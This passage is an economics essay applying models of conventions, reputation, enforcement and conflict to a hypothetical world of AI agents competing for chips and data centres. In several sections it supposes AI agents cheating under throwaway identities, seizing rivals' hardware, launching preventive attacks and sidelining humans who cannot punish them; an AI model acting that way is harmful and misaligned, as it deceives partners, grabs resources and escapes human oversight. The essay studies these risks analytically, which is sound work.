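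That figure assumes that the rules condemn everything C regards as cheating. If they condemn only some of it, C gets only that share of the 18. C gives up 8 by joining the boycott, so joining is worthwhile only if the rules condemn at least 44% of what C regards as cheating. If C thinks there is a one in ten chance that B will stay out, the minimum rises to 49%.

Several familiar features of law follow from this requirement:

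- The rules must be public, because A has to know what will provoke a boycott, and B and C have to reach the same verdict.
- They must be general enough for each buyer to predict how they will apply to deals that nobody has thought of yet.
- They must be stable, because C pays for a boycott today in order to have protection later.

Where the rules are unclear, someone must give a final answer, and Hadfield and Weingast suggest this is why a legal system usually has a single supreme court. The court must also be neutral. If B used its own judgement as the common rule, C could not predict the results and would have little reason to join. The court also does better if it lets the buyers explain their circumstances, because their needs differ and change.

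Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can exist but do not show how agents would arrive at one. The order is also fragile because one missed boycott ends it, although they expect a more forgiving version could work. The seller in their model can only deliver properly or cut corners, and one that could also attack buyers for boycotting it would be much harder to discipline.

### Restraining a ruler

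Societies with a state still need this kind of coordination. Hadfield and Weingast argued in a later paper, which Econlib summarises, that the rule of law is stable only when private parties do a substantial part of the enforcement. Otherwise it is unclear what would make the government follow its own rules.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the control of a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose B and C each hold goods worth 8, and a ruler tries to take 3 from C. They can stop the ruler only if both resist, and each loses 1 by resisting. If both resist, C ends up with 7 instead of 5, but B, whose goods were not threatened, ends up with 7 instead of 8. The ruler can weaken B's reason to resist even further by giving B some of what it takes from C.

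B has a reason to help C resist the ruler if it expects C to return the help when the ruler turns on B. They also need to agree on which acts call for resistance, or one may resist while the other waits. Weingast describes this coordination problem as hard for citizens to solve on their own, because a ruler's act affects them differently. A constitution can supply the agreement by marking limits that everyone knows, and the ruler then keeps to them out of self-interest. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) finds that constitutions often come out of crises and uses England's Glorious Revolution as a main example.

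The strongest AI agent could play the part of the ruler. B and C could restrain it in this way only if it could not defeat the two of them combined.

### Unjust divisions and excluded agents

The Bourgeois players described above get 2 each on average because each is the owner half the time. If A were always the owner and B always the intruder, A would get 4 in every encounter and B would get nothing. B would still yield, because fighting would give it −3 on average. A convention can therefore sustain a very unequal division, whether or not it is just. Friedman makes the same point about land. Almost every piece of it has probably been stolen at least once, yet billions of people respect claims to it that seem "morally arbitrary or clearly unjust".

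In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson suggests that if agents share an idea of justice, the just division may stand out from the others, and even selfish agents will then settle on it. But they must already share that idea, and a division that has lasted for years also stands out, so they may settle on that one even if it is less fair.

Excluded agents may still refuse to follow the convention. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that the convention itself affects how much an animal gains by winning a fight and how much it loses by being defeated. Where everyone respects ownership, a winner keeps its territory for a long time, so winning is worth more. An animal without a territory has little future to lose, even if it dies in the fight. He called the result the desperado effect.

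Suppose a data centre is worth 100 to an agent over its lifetime, and an agent without one can expect to gain only 5 by looking for unclaimed machines. The agent without one gains by attacking an owner if its chance of winning is above 5%, even if defeat would destroy it. As unclaimed machines become scarcer, it will accept worse odds. Owners then have to win fights to keep their data centres, because being stronger no longer guarantees that others will leave them alone.

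Grafen's argument applies only where holdings last, vacant ones are rare and an agent can achieve nothing without one. It does not apply to speckled wood butterflies, because the patches of sunlight they compete for soon disappear while others form. Nor does it apply to a rule that favours the old, because the young can expect their turn. But data centres last for years, and an AI agent needs hardware to run at all. A convention among such agents would be safer if newcomers had some way to acquire hardware peacefully.

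Grafen also cautions that animals can appear to respect ownership when they don't. An intruder may leave many territories quickly because it is only checking whether each one is empty or has a weak owner, and it may later fight the weakest owner it has found.

Hadfield and Weingast's common rules only have to serve the agents whose help is necessary for an effective boycott. If two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the rules may allow the seller to cheat a peasant. The peasant's complaint then triggers no boycott, and the order is just as stable. Humans could end up in the peasant's position if AI agents could punish one another without human help.

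Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that rules are more likely to take hold if they apply to abstract persons instead of named individuals, since the institution that makes the rules can't predict in detail what each buyer will regard as a wrong. Such rules might protect humans even though nobody needed human support. But "AI agents" is also an abstract category, and a rule that protected only AI agents would satisfy everyone whose participation mattered.

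## Models of repeated dealing and reputation

A boycott deters cheating only if the cheater cares enough about the trade it would lose. Economists can calculate how much it must care, both when two agents keep dealing with each other and when strangers trade and may never meet again.

### The threshold for honesty between two agents

Let R be what an agent gets each period from honest trade, T what it gets in the period when it cheats an honest partner, and P what it gets in each period after trust ends. As in the exchange of machine time, the agents never trade again once one has cheated. If the discount factor is δ, an agent that stays honest gets

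R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

and one that cheats now gets

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Honesty is at least as good when R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

Suppose honest trade is worth 10 a period to A, and cheating is worth 40 once and nothing afterwards. The threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. At that level of patience, the extra 30 that A gains by cheating equals the present value of the future trade it gives up. The table shows how the threshold rises when A's situation changes.

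| A's situation | T | R | P | Lowest discount factor for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| There is more to steal | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| A can earn 8 a period without trading | 40 | 10 | 8 | 0.94 |
| B takes five periods to notice the cheating | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.94 |

A very capable agent may be in several of these situations at once, because it can steal more, hide the theft for longer and manage better alone. The condition has to hold for each agent separately, so B's heavy dependence on the trade doesn't keep A honest. The formula also assumes that B can still withhold something after A cheats, which is false if A has taken everything B owns.

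Frequent dealing makes honesty easier to sustain, because the next deal comes sooner and A discounts it less. Dealing in several goods helps only if the deals differ. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains that ten identical deals multiply both the gain from cheating and the later loss by ten, so the threshold stays the same. But suppose A and B also trade electricity, where honesty is worth 10 and cheating 15. If cheating on either deal ends both, the combined threshold is 35/55, or about 0.64. Agents with a discount factor of 0.7 could keep both agreements, though the first would fail by itself.

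According to the folk theorem for repeated games, sufficiently patient agents who can see each other's actions can sustain almost any outcome that gives each agent more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. An arrangement that gives one agent nearly all the gains from trade can therefore be as self-enforcing as an equal split.

### Trade among strangers

An agent in a large population may never meet the same partner twice. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show that cheating can still be deterred if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. In their scheme, an agent that has cheated regains good standing by dealing honestly with its next partner while that partner cheats it. Suppose an agent loses 30 when it is cheated. An agent that cheats gains 30 now but loses 40 in the next period, because it gets −30 instead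 of 10. The threshold is again 0.75, even though the victim never meets the cheater again. The next partner gains by carrying out the punishment, and others would punish that partner for failing to do so.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) found that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only what has happened to itself. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that this works through contagion. Every agent starts out honest, but an agent that has been cheated cheats all its later partners. Those partners do the same, and eventually the cheating reaches the agent that started it.

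The number of agents that cheat roughly doubles each period at first, so contagion reaches half the agents after about ten periods in a population of a thousand and about twenty in a population of a million. The first cheat can exploit honest partners in the meantime, and deterring it with the payoffs above takes a discount factor of about 0.97 among a thousand agents and 0.985 among a million. This is demanding but not impossible for agents that trade many times a day.

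A bigger difficulty is that some agents may cheat whatever the others do. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that if each agent has even a small fixed chance of being such a cheat, cooperation among anonymous agents almost disappears in a large enough population, however patient the agents are. When there are already many cheats, one more hardly changes how others behave, so an honest agent loses little by cheating too. Recognising partners doesn't help much if each pair meets too rarely. Wolitzky explains that gossip does help, because two agents that meet can tell each other about everyone else.

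Kandori's second main result is that agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with its conduct. The label may have to reflect the circumstances as well as the act. If B refuses to deliver to a known cheat, a record that shows only B's failure to deliver makes B look like a cheat too. Wolitzky describes two remedies. The record can also show what B's partners did, or agents can punish cheats by declining to trade with them at all, which an agent would not want to do to an honest partner.

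### A judge who sells information

Milgrom and colleagues model a judge who keeps such records but has no power to make anyone pay. They based the model on the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Naked Capitalism (2015) reports that the fairs had public courts and no private judges, but the logic of the model does not depend on which kind the fairs had.

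In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can observe anyone else's dealings. Without the judge, everyone would cheat. With the judge, each deal goes as follows:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether its partner has failed to pay damages in the past.
2. The two traders deal with each other, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated it can pay to bring a complaint, but only if it made an enquiry in step 1.
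4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is true.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. If it doesn't pay, the judge records the debt and reveals it to anyone who enquires later.

Traders deal honestly only if both have made enquiries and neither has an unpaid debt. A trader that skips the enquiry can expect its partner to cheat it and cannot complain afterwards. Each trader therefore buys information to protect itself, and their combined enquiries prevent a cheat that refuses to pay from finding another honest partner.

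Damages must be large enough to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than give up trading. Suppose an enquiry costs 1, a complaint costs 5, and the other payoffs are as before. At a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth 81 after enquiry fees, so damages must be between 30, the cheat's gain, and 81. The lowest discount factor that works is about 0.77, slightly more than the 0.75 needed when two agents deal with each other repeatedly.

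The system also works when costs are much higher. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, an enquiry takes a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any damages is lost in transfer. Traders with a discount factor of 0.9 stay honest. Because nobody cheats in equilibrium, they pay only for the enquiries. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that the state's later role was to make enforcement cheaper, since a court that can seize property spares traders the cost of checking every partner.

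A corrupt judge could threaten to invent a debt unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may refuse if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand repeatedly. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing. The researchers thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide debts that a cheat really owes.

The economist Avinash Dixit modeled a similar problem in *Economic Governance 2* (2007), in which someone who sells information about traders can take a bribe from one side to let it cheat the other. The fee for the information must be high enough that the seller would rather keep earning it than take the bribe, but low enough that the traders keep enough of their gains to stay honest themselves. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, the fee must be between 3.3 and 6.7 out of the 10 that each trader gains from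 an honest deal. Below a discount factor of about 0.86, no fee meets both conditions.

Dixit compares this with an enforcer, such as a mafia boss, who sells customers protection by punishing anyone who cheats them. Fear of punishment keeps the customers honest, so the enforcer can charge them the full 10. Suppose traders would still get 2 each with no enforcement, when everyone cheats. Paying 10 for enforcement leaves them worse off than that, but if only one trader refused to pay, everyone else could cheat it and it would have to stop trading. A powerful AI agent that sold protection could similarly take all the gains from the honest trade it enforced.

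An AI agent that sold only information would have less power over its customers, but it would have no way to pressure a cheat that did not need to trade. The records would also need protection from any agent able to alter them.

### How honest trade shrinks as the world grows

Milgrom and colleagues considered it a weakness that their model has only one trading centre, because it leaves out how news of cheating gets from one place to another. In Dixit (2003), *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, distance is the main concern. It can be geographic, economic or social. The traders are spread around a circle, and each meets one random partner and later another. Three things change with distance:

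- Traders are less likely to meet partners who are far away.
- Honest trade with distant partners is worth more.
- News of cheating is less likely to reach traders who are far from the victim.

A trader deals honestly with its first partner if the gain from cheating is smaller than the loss it expects when it meets its second partner. Everyone is honest in a small enough world, but beyond a critical size, traders are honest only with partners within a certain distance, which usually shrinks as the world grows.

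Suppose A lives in the largest world where everyone is honest, and new traders then join on the far side of the circle. If A cheats a distant partner, some traders there may now be too far from the victim to hear about it, which makes cheating safer. But A also risks losing valuable trade with the newcomers, which discourages cheating. Dixit's calculations show that the first effect is larger for plausible parameter values. If news fades quickly enough with distance, honest trade can disappear altogether.

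Growth can therefore make traders poorer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of meeting a partner at distance x is proportional to e^(−x) and the gain from honest trade is e^(x/2). If the farthest partners are at distance 1 and everyone is honest, each trader gains 1.24 on average. If the world then grew without limit but trade stayed honest only up to distance 1, the average gain would fall to 0.79, because many meetings would be with partners too distant to trust.

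Traders could pay for outside enforcement instead. This isn't worth the cost in a small world, where they are honest anyway, but it may be in a very large one. Traders do worst in worlds of middling size, which are too large for self-governance and too small to justify paying an enforcer.

AI agents could send news across the world almost instantly, so honest trade could extend to a much larger group than it did among medieval merchants. But agents would have to believe the news, and they might distrust reports from agents with very different designs. Dixit, in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, considers a partial remedy in which a monitor in each local market passes news of cheating to monitors elsewhere. Leeson, in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, argues that strangers can also reduce the social distance between them by sending signals before they trade.

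### Cheap new identities

An agent that can change its name can escape a bad reputation. If others treat newcomers as well as established traders, a cheat loses nothing by starting again under a new name. P then equals R in the formula for honesty, and the threshold rises to 1, which no agent can reach.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) studied this problem on the early internet. In its model, newcomers replace a fixed fraction of traders each period. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old trader with a new name. If names were permanent, traders could keep each other honest by punishing only recent cheaters. With free name changes, they could instead threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after any cheating, but then a single mistake or malicious trader would end cooperation for all.

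A sturdier solution is to make newcomers accept worse treatment at first. An established trader sometimes cheats a newcomer, who must tolerate this before others will treat it well. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices. This works if a cheat would lose more by starting again as a newcomer than it gains by cheating. With the payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat gains 30, so starting again must reduce its payoff in the next period by at least 33.

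Distrust of newcomers also hurts the honest ones. In Friedman and Resnick's model, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each trader, while a cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If a tenth of the traders leave each period, dues (the losses newcomers must accept before others trust them) reduce the average payoff by about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where traders sometimes make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when traders can easily take new names.

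An entry fee could replace the dues, but it works badly when some traders are much richer than others. A fee large enough to deter a rich trader from cheating and re-entering may keep a poor one out. AI agents with unequal wealth would face the same problem.

When agents can't find out how a new partner treated its previous partners, they can start with small deals and raise the stakes as trust builds. An agent that cheats then has to start again with small deals with someone new. But Ghosh and Ray (2023) point out in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* that two new partners may both want to skip the slow start, which would make cheating attractive again for everyone. They show that uncertainty about a partner's patience can remove the temptation to skip it, because each partner then has its own reason to go slowly.

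Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identity that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs a new name without seeing it, so the name stays anonymous but the person cannot get another. Ford and Strauss propose handing out such identities at in-person gatherings.

Reputation is much harder to rely on among AI agents, because it is unclear what counts as one agent. An agent could run a thousand copies of itself under different names, let one of them cheat a trading partner, and then delete it. The other copies would keep their good reputations. Even a name with a long record might be a poor guide to future behavior, since someone could retrain the agent or put a different program behind the name.

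One answer would be to give each data centre a single name and hold it responsible for everything that runs there. An agent that owned a data centre could not easily build another each time it wanted a fresh start, and it would have reason to stop its copies from cheating. But agents that rented their hardware would have no reputation of their own, and an agent with many data centres could sacrifice one name and still have others.

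### Agents that read each other's code

An agent that could show others how it makes decisions might not need a reputation. In a program equilibrium, each agent chooses a program that can read the other's source code before it acts, and neither could gain by choosing a different program. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to Howard in 1988 and its further formalisation to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Suppose A and B both use a program that cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. If A switches to a program that cheats, B's program detects the difference and cheats too, so both agents do best to cooperate even if they meet only once. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a harmless comment to one copy would end the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in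 the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, so their code need not match. Another approach is for each program to simulate the other, but two such programs could go on simulating each other for ever. A program described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) escapes this loop by occasionally cooperating without running the simulation. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium even with open code, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes. B would also have to understand A's code and be sure that A was really running it, which would be difficult if A were much more capable and controlled its own hardware.

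## Models of unequal and shifting power

An agent far more capable than the others may have little to fear from a boycott or a fight. Hobbes assumed in *Leviathan* that no such agent exists, because people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest.

Hume considered extreme inequality of power in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry*. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them regret any provocation. Humanity would oblige people to treat the creatures gently, but the rules of justice would not apply, and the creatures could own nothing. Hume wrote that "our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold their possessions.

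Hume thought people already stood in this position towards animals. Europeans had imagined they stood in the same position towards the peoples of America, and had abandoned justice and humanity in dealing with them. Men in many nations also denied women property, but Hume thought women could usually break up the men's alliance. So the strong may treat others as helpless when they are not, and a group's strength depends on staying united.

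In Hume's account, self-sufficiency can make justice useless, just as weakness can. He imagined people who each had every faculty needed to survive and reproduce alone. They would gain nothing from one another's restraint, so they would have no reason to practise it. A very capable AI agent could be self-sufficient and also much stronger than the agents around it.

### How large a gap ownership can survive

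In the Hawk-Dove example, intruders left owners alone partly because each side had an even chance of losing a fight. Now let the intruder win with probability p. The prize is still worth 4, and the loser still pays 10 for its injuries. Attacking an owner that fights back is worth

4p − 10(1−p)

to the intruder. This is positive only when p is above 10/14, or about 71%. An intruder with a 60% chance of winning is the stronger animal, but it would lose 1.6 on average by attacking, so it does better to leave.

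The convention can decide who gets the prize as long as each side's chance of winning a fight is between 29% and 71%. Outside that range, the stronger side gains by fighting, whatever the other side does. The weaker side does best to give way, so the stronger side takes the prize without a fight.

An owner is safe from an intruder whose chance of winning a fight is below a limit, which equals the cost of injury divided by the sum of that cost and the value of the prize. For a prize worth 4, the limit is about 96% if an injury costs 100, but only 56% if it costs 5. A capability gap can therefore weaken ownership both because the more capable agent is more likely to win and because it may lose less if defeated.

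B could still protect itself by reducing what A would gain from winning. If any fight were certain to do at least 4 worth of damage to the attacker, even an attacker sure to win would gain nothing. B might achieve this by preparing to wreck its own chips, though A would have to believe that B would do it.

### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which agents are ranked from strongest to weakest and everyone knows the ranking. An agent can take whatever it likes from anyone weaker, at no cost. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which no agent could make itself better off by taking something from a weaker agent or from what nobody holds.

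Such a division always exists. The strongest agent takes the bundle of goods it likes best, the next strongest takes the best of what is left, and so on. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, this is the only equilibrium. It is also efficient, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The strongest agent already has its favourite bundle, so any change to that bundle would harm it. If that bundle stays fixed, any change to the next agent's bundle would harm the next agent, and so on down the order.

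Suppose there are 100 chips. A can use 60, and B and C can use 30 each. If A is the strongest and C the weakest, A takes 60, B takes 30 and C gets the last 10. Nobody fights, and holdings stay the same from day to day. C's chips look like property, but C keeps them only because the others have no use for them. If A found a use for 90 chips, B would have 10 left and C would have none.

The model depends on this limit to what each agent can use. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without it the strongest agent would get everything. They defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, but accept that the desire for wealth has no such bound. An AI agent that could always put more computing power to work would be closer to the unbounded case. They also suggest reading the limit as the most an agent can protect, but then the result may no longer be efficient.

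A strong agent might also insist on a production method that leaves little for weaker agents, even if another method would serve it equally well, because it loses nothing by wasting what they would otherwise have had. For example, a strong agent A might cool its chips with water that a weaker agent B needs, when it could use air instead.

Rubinstein intended the model partly as a criticism of how economists praise markets. Market and jungle outcomes can both be efficient, but the first depends on what each agent owned at the start and the second on how strong each agent was. So anyone judging whether an order among AI agents would be acceptable has to ask whether the starting distribution of wealth or power was acceptable, even if the agents have used up every opportunity for mutual gain.

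### The paradox of power and its limits

In the jungle, taking uses up no resources. The poorer side can do much better when agents must give up production to make weapons. In one model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, A and B contest everything they produce, and their weapons determine their shares. If they are equally productive and decisiveness is 1, each puts a quarter of their combined resources into weapons, as long as the poorer agent starts with more than a third as much as the richer one.

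For example, suppose A starts with 140 and B with 60. Both spend 50 on weapons, so A produces 90 and B produces 10, but each ends up with 50. This is Hirshleifer's paradox of power in its strongest form. B gives up most of its own production because it gains more from a share of A's output.

If B has less than a third of A's resources, it spends them all on weapons and lives off what A produces. B's share of the output is then the square root of its share of the combined resources. An agent with 10% of the resources gets 32% of the output, and one with 1% gets 10%. A could reduce B's share by arming more heavily, but it would end up with less output because it would have fewer resources left for production.

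The paradox has limits. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side does gain ground when decisiveness is high enough. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that greater wealth also brings greater power if the agents dislike risk or if production needs inputs from both sides.

The model also assumes that a unit of B's weapons is as effective as a unit of A's, which may be false if there is a capability gap. Suppose A and B each start with 100, but one unit of A's weapons is as effective as 100 of B's. With decisiveness still at 1, A spends 9 on weapons and B spends 91. They produce 100 between them, and A takes 91 of it, even though B spends ten times as much on weapons. B can make up for having fewer resources by fighting harder, but not for a gap in effectiveness this large.

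A cannot remove B in this model. An agent with 1% of the resources deprives A of a tenth of all output, so a patient A might give up a great deal to remove it permanently.

### When patience favours seizure

Suppose trade with B is worth 10 to A in each period, but A could instead seize B's data centre and earn 12 per period forever. B could not retaliate or withhold later trade, because nothing would be left of it. Seizure would therefore earn A an extra 2 per period, which has a present value of 2/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor. A will refrain from attacking only if it would lose at least that much in the war.

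A's losses from a war would have to be 20 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. In the models of repeated trade, patience made honesty easier because a patient cheat cared more about the trade it would lose. A permanent seizure brings no such loss, and a patient agent cares more about the income from the machines it has taken.

This changes if B might survive an attack. Suppose B has hidden copies of itself, and any survivors would sabotage A, cutting its income to 8 a period. If the chance that some survive is above one half, A's expected income after an attack is less than 10 a period, and a sufficiently patient A will again prefer peace.

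A might also prefer to leave B in place and take most of what it produces. If the data centre yields 20 a period when B runs it but only 12 when A does, A can demand 13 and leave B with 7. Both are then better off than if A seized the data centre. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) find that adding conflict to economic models can make prices depend on power, so a payment like this might look like ordinary trade. B would be much worse off if A learned to run the machines as well as B can.

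Patience can lead to war even when neither side is stronger. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two evenly matched agents that divide a prize each period and must keep paying for weapons as long as both survive. A fight destroys part of one period's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner keeps every later prize and no longer needs weapons. If D is what the fight destroys and E is their combined spending on weapons each period, the agents fight when the discount factor is above D/(D+E).

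McBride and Skaperdas tested this with 72 students in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The prize was 100, each player paid 30 for weapons, and a fight destroyed 30, which gives a threshold of one third. The chance that a match would continue for another round served as the discount factor. Players chose only once per match, and if either chose to fight, both had to.

| Chance of another round | Expected value of settling | Expected value of fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
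|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought far more often when winning also brought future gains. Many still settled even when fighting was worth almost twice as much as settling on average, which McBride and Skaperdas think may reflect a dislike of risk.

Their experiment permanently removed losers from the contest. In another experiment, by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, repeated interaction considerably reduced the effort players put into taking from each other. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of early conflict. Players who expect to meet again after a fight can learn to leave each other alone, which they can't do if the loser is eliminated.

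Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that agents wasted more on conflict when they valued the future more and when their resources could grow faster. AI agents that expected their economy to expand quickly might therefore have more to gain from an early victory.

### Declining power and the commitment problem

A weaker agent may also attack if it expects to become weaker still. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why two states fight when some peaceful division would leave both better off than a destructive war. A commitment problem arises when they cannot reach such a deal because one side will later have reason to break it.

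Suppose A and B share output worth 100 in each period and value future output as much as present output. The winner of a war would own everything, but the damage would reduce output by a fifth in every period. B has a 60% chance of winning a war now. From the next period on, B will have only a 20% chance, because A is about to complete a much better model.

If B attacks now, it can expect 60% of 80, or 48, in each period. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in this period. After that, A could expect 64 a period from a war, so B can keep at most 36.

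| Periods remaining | B's total from attacking now | The most B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 244 |
| 6 | 288 | 280 |
| 10 | 480 | 424 |

B prefers war when at least six periods remain. If the agents expected to go on forever, B would attack at any discount factor above about 0.81.

Both agents would do better than in a war if A paid B 50 in each of six periods. Each would then get 300, while a war would give B 288 and A 192 on average. But from the second period on, A could demand 64, so B has no reason to believe that A would keep paying 50. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same situation between states. Both sides would like the rising state to give a guarantee, but they know it would be worthless once that state was dominant.

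Under Powell's general condition, a sufficiently patient agent attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of output that would survive a war, exceeds the fraction that war would destroy. The fall must exceed 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of output, and about 5.3 points if it destroys a twentieth. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points.

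Patience also makes this kind of war more likely. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* quotes the political scientists Streich and Levy, who contrast this effect with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience helps.

A slower shift is less dangerous. Suppose B's chance of winning fell by 10 points in each of four periods, from 60% to 20%. A could then let B have all the output for four periods, because A would expect to do well enough afterwards to make up for it. B would prefer war only if at least 22 periods remained. The risk depends on how fast one agent overtakes another, so a sudden advance in AI could be much more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size.

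A could also pay B more at the start. In the six-period example, B is only 8 short of what it expects from attacking, and A expects 320 from peace, so A would willingly pay the 8 from its savings. McBride and Skaperdas point out that war in models like Powell's depends on a limit to what one side can pay the other at once. An agent that had stored wealth or could borrow might pay enough to prevent an attack during the dangerous period.

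Both agents in this example know each other's strength exactly, so better information would not prevent the war. Powell argues that ignorance is often a poor explanation for real wars. He cites Fearon's observation that both sides in a civil war usually understand each other well after a few years of fighting, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

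A could remove B's reason to attack by showing B a program that makes A pay 50 a period, but only if A could not change the program after becoming stronger.

A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem between evenly matched agents. Suppose each would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 35% if the other did. An agent that waits risks a first strike that would cut its chance of winning by 30 points. If war destroys a fifth of output and both agents are patient, any first-strike advantage above 25 points rules out a lasting peace. Cyberattacks that could disable a rival before it responded might give AI agents such an advantage.

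The agents bargain over chips, but chips also give them power, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the two sides never fight as long as small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. Each time, the stronger side demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving way. B could therefore lose its data centre a few chips at a time without ever being better off fighting. David Friedman expected B to fight over even 1% of its chips, but his argument required a line that both sides recognised and a belief that B would defend it.

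Fighting can still break out if a single concession would suddenly shift the balance of power. Powell's examples include a mountain pass and a river crossing. For AI agents, the concession might be the only power station in reach. If war would destroy a fifth of output, the balance would have to shift by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain between patient agents.

A shift in power within one side can also start a war with another. Powell considers a ruling faction that cannot make a binding deal with its domestic rivals. Suppose the faction has a 50% chance of staying in power in peacetime but a 90% chance after a victory, and that whoever is out of power gets a fifth of the side's resources. The side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything. The faction would insist that its side get two thirds of what the two sides are dividing, but the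 other side would rather fight than give up more than 55%. An agent whose copies all shared one goal would avoid this problem, but an alliance of different agents might not.

### Coalitions against the strong

In Hobbes's account, weak people can defeat a strong one by acting together. This is not always possible in a pillage game, where a group can take what others hold if it is stronger than the agents that resist it. Suppose an agent's strength equals its number of chips and fighting uses up no chips. If A holds 60 of the 100 chips and B and C hold 20 each, A can take everything, even if B and C join forces.

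If A holds 50 chips and B and C hold 25 each, A is twice as strong as C. But if A took C's chips, it would hold 75 and could take B's next. B can see this, so it helps C, and together they are strong enough to stop A. B does not have to care about C or follow any rule against theft to do this.

An equal division is less secure. If A, B and C each hold a third of the chips, A and B can together take C's third and end up with half each. Neither could then rob the other, so neither has a reason to defend C.

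The 50–25–25 division is also fragile. If A gained one more chip, B and C could no longer match it. If they see A growing faster than they are, they have a motive to attack while they still have a chance, as in Powell's model. A coalition strong enough to contain a capable agent may therefore attack it first.

Allies also have to divide what they win. Garfinkel and Skaperdas review models in which group members defeat their rivals and then compete with each other over the prize. Groups still tend to reduce total conflict compared with individuals competing alone. If members could commit in advance to a way of sharing, a single group that included everyone would be most efficient. When settling disputes inside the group uses up resources, a single group is generally no longer efficient, and the size of group that can last depends on how well it manages those disputes.

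Copies of one AI agent might need few resources to settle disputes with each other, because they could share goals and inspect one another's work. An alliance of different agents would have to devote more resources to negotiating and to guarding against members changing sides. If so, one agent with many copies could outgrow any alliance of its rivals even without better weapons. This is a conjecture from the models, and it could be wrong if an agent's copies don't keep the same goals.

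### Can enforcers stay independent?

A lasting coalition may begin to enforce rules among its members. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude from research on the state that hierarchical rule tends to reduce conflict inside a group but moves it to a higher level, where rulers fight each other in a more organised way. They also note that for much of history the highest material rewards went to specialists in violence, such as knights, or to those who had power over these specialists.

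Agents might instead buy protection from competing enforcers. The enforcers could send disputes between their customers to an arbitrator rather than fight over them. This order would be polycentric, meaning that several independent bodies make and enforce rules and none is supreme.

Competition among enforcers could fail if customers preferred the enforcer most likely to win a fight. The largest enforcer would attract more customers, and their fees would make it stronger. If decisiveness was above 1, even a small lead could grow until no other enforcer could resist. The winner would be a sovereign, though none of its customers had set out to create one. If decisiveness was low, or if large enforcers were much harder to run, several could survive.

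The enforcers might also collude against their customers. To keep the peace, they must be able to shut out any enforcer that ignores an arbitrator's ruling, but they could use the same power to shut out honest newcomers and keep prices high. Their incentives to cooperate would differ in the two cases. Each enforcer has its own reason to avoid one that ignores rulings, because its customers could lose their property in disputes with that enforcer's customers. If the enforcers fixed prices, however, each could gain by secretly charging less than the others.

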